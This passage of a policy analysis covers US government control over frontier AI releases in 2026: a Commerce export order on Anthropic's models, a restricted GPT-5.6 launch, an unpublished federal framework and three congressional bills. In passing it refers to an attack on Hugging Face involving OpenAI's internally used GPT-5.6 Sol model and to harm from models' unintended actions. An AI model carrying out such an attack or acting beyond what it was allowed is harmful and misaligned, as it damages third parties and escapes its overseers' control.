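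Anthropic had few ways to appeal. Export regulations generally let a company ask the department's under secretary for export controls to reconsider a decision, but Lutnick, his superior, had signed this one. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Challengers can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did so on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

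### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it limited them to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

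The attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol, began three days later. The government had spent two weeks controlling which customers could use GPT-5.6, but this gave it no control over how OpenAI itself used the model.

According to the CNBC report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), the US government has begun deciding which organisations get early access to new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI previously made themselves. But a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

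The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details. Those companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Outsiders therefore don't know the hacking score at which a model becomes "covered", or what happens if the government objects to a release. Conner found these and other questions still open in October. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, objected that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026)).

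The framework reportedly does not restrict open models, which anyone can download and run, once their developers have released them. In Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China "doesn't care about that". The framework may therefore delay American models while comparable Chinese ones spread freely.

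Conner argues in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to licensing but that together they did. His think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion. Both are probably right about the effect on companies. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen a rival lose its two newest models. However, the evidence is limited to one order and one request, both in June, and the unpublished framework may leave companies more freedom than those events suggest.

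### A halt by the government and a halt by directors

The Commerce Department acted on the models three days after their public launch. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may be unable to act on models that are already public, but it is better placed before a launch, when it can delay the release by asking for more data. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Testers had found no general way around them, so both the company and the government learned late of the problem Amazon reported.

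Government experts have information that directors cannot get, such as which flaws foreign hackers are already exploiting. But the department did not have to consult the agencies with this information. Its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). OpenAI's committee includes two AI researchers and a former head of the NSA, but they presumably don't have access to the NSA's current secrets.

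Neither the department nor the committee has given the public much explanation. OpenAI's managers know what data the committee wants, and therefore what would end the delay, whereas Anthropic had to work out from conversations with officials what would satisfy them.

Courts would rarely review a committee's decision, because the business judgment rule protects directors and customers have no right to a product the company chooses not to sell. This lack of review is fairly easy to accept when a company restrains itself. The case for judicial review is much stronger when the government restrains a company against its will, but export law makes it difficult to obtain.

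Unlike a board committee, the government can also impose the same limit on every American developer, so that careful companies don't fall behind. In June the department gave up this advantage by restricting only Anthropic. Rozenshtein noted reports that the department had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

### Discretion, secrecy and political use

The best argument for wide discretion is that a dangerous model can do harm long before an agency finishes writing a rule. Some of the evidence may be classified, and publishing an exact threshold could help developers design models to pass the test. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's approach, argues that early access will help the government understand new models and protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic and Conner object to the lack of a clear, public process,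 but they accept that the government should be able to block or restrict an unsafe model.

The most serious danger is political use of this control. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February and was fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, saying it showed his department had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Conner warned that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or delay a company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

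It is hard to tell how far politics influenced the June order. The government also limited OpenAI, which was on much better terms with it, and lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days. But it sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic an order. Sacks says this was because Anthropic had already refused a request. Outsiders can't check this without the government's records. A published standard would have made favouritism easier to detect.

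Without a standard, it is also hard for companies to know what to fix. All models have some jailbreaks, and Anthropic argued that applying the June standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, asks whether the government can now shut down a model whenever someone reports a flaw.

The need for speed can justify issuing an order before fully explaining it, but not withholding the explanation once the emergency is over or disclosing the rules only to the companies they apply to. Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish who decides, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal.

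### Three federal proposals

By December 2026, members of Congress had made three main proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government statutory power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
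|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases, limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight |

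The revised FRONTIER Act would change enforcement the least, because developers would have no federal safety standard to meet. It has also lost some Republican support. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the original version in July, has not formally joined the revised bill. The original included independent audits and incident reports but would have overridden some state laws.

The MONITOR Act would give the administration's current practice a basis in statute. A developer would have to wait for approval, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, but courts could judge a refusal against the statute. Much would still depend on how independent the verification organisations were from the developers they tested.

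The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most information. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would give them a better chance of noticing a problem like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The act would also make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others, so even directors who cared only about shareholders would have a financial reason to ask about such risks.

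Any of the three proposals that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. The government could therefore stop a model more than a year before it had to have the evaluators and standards in place to judge one.
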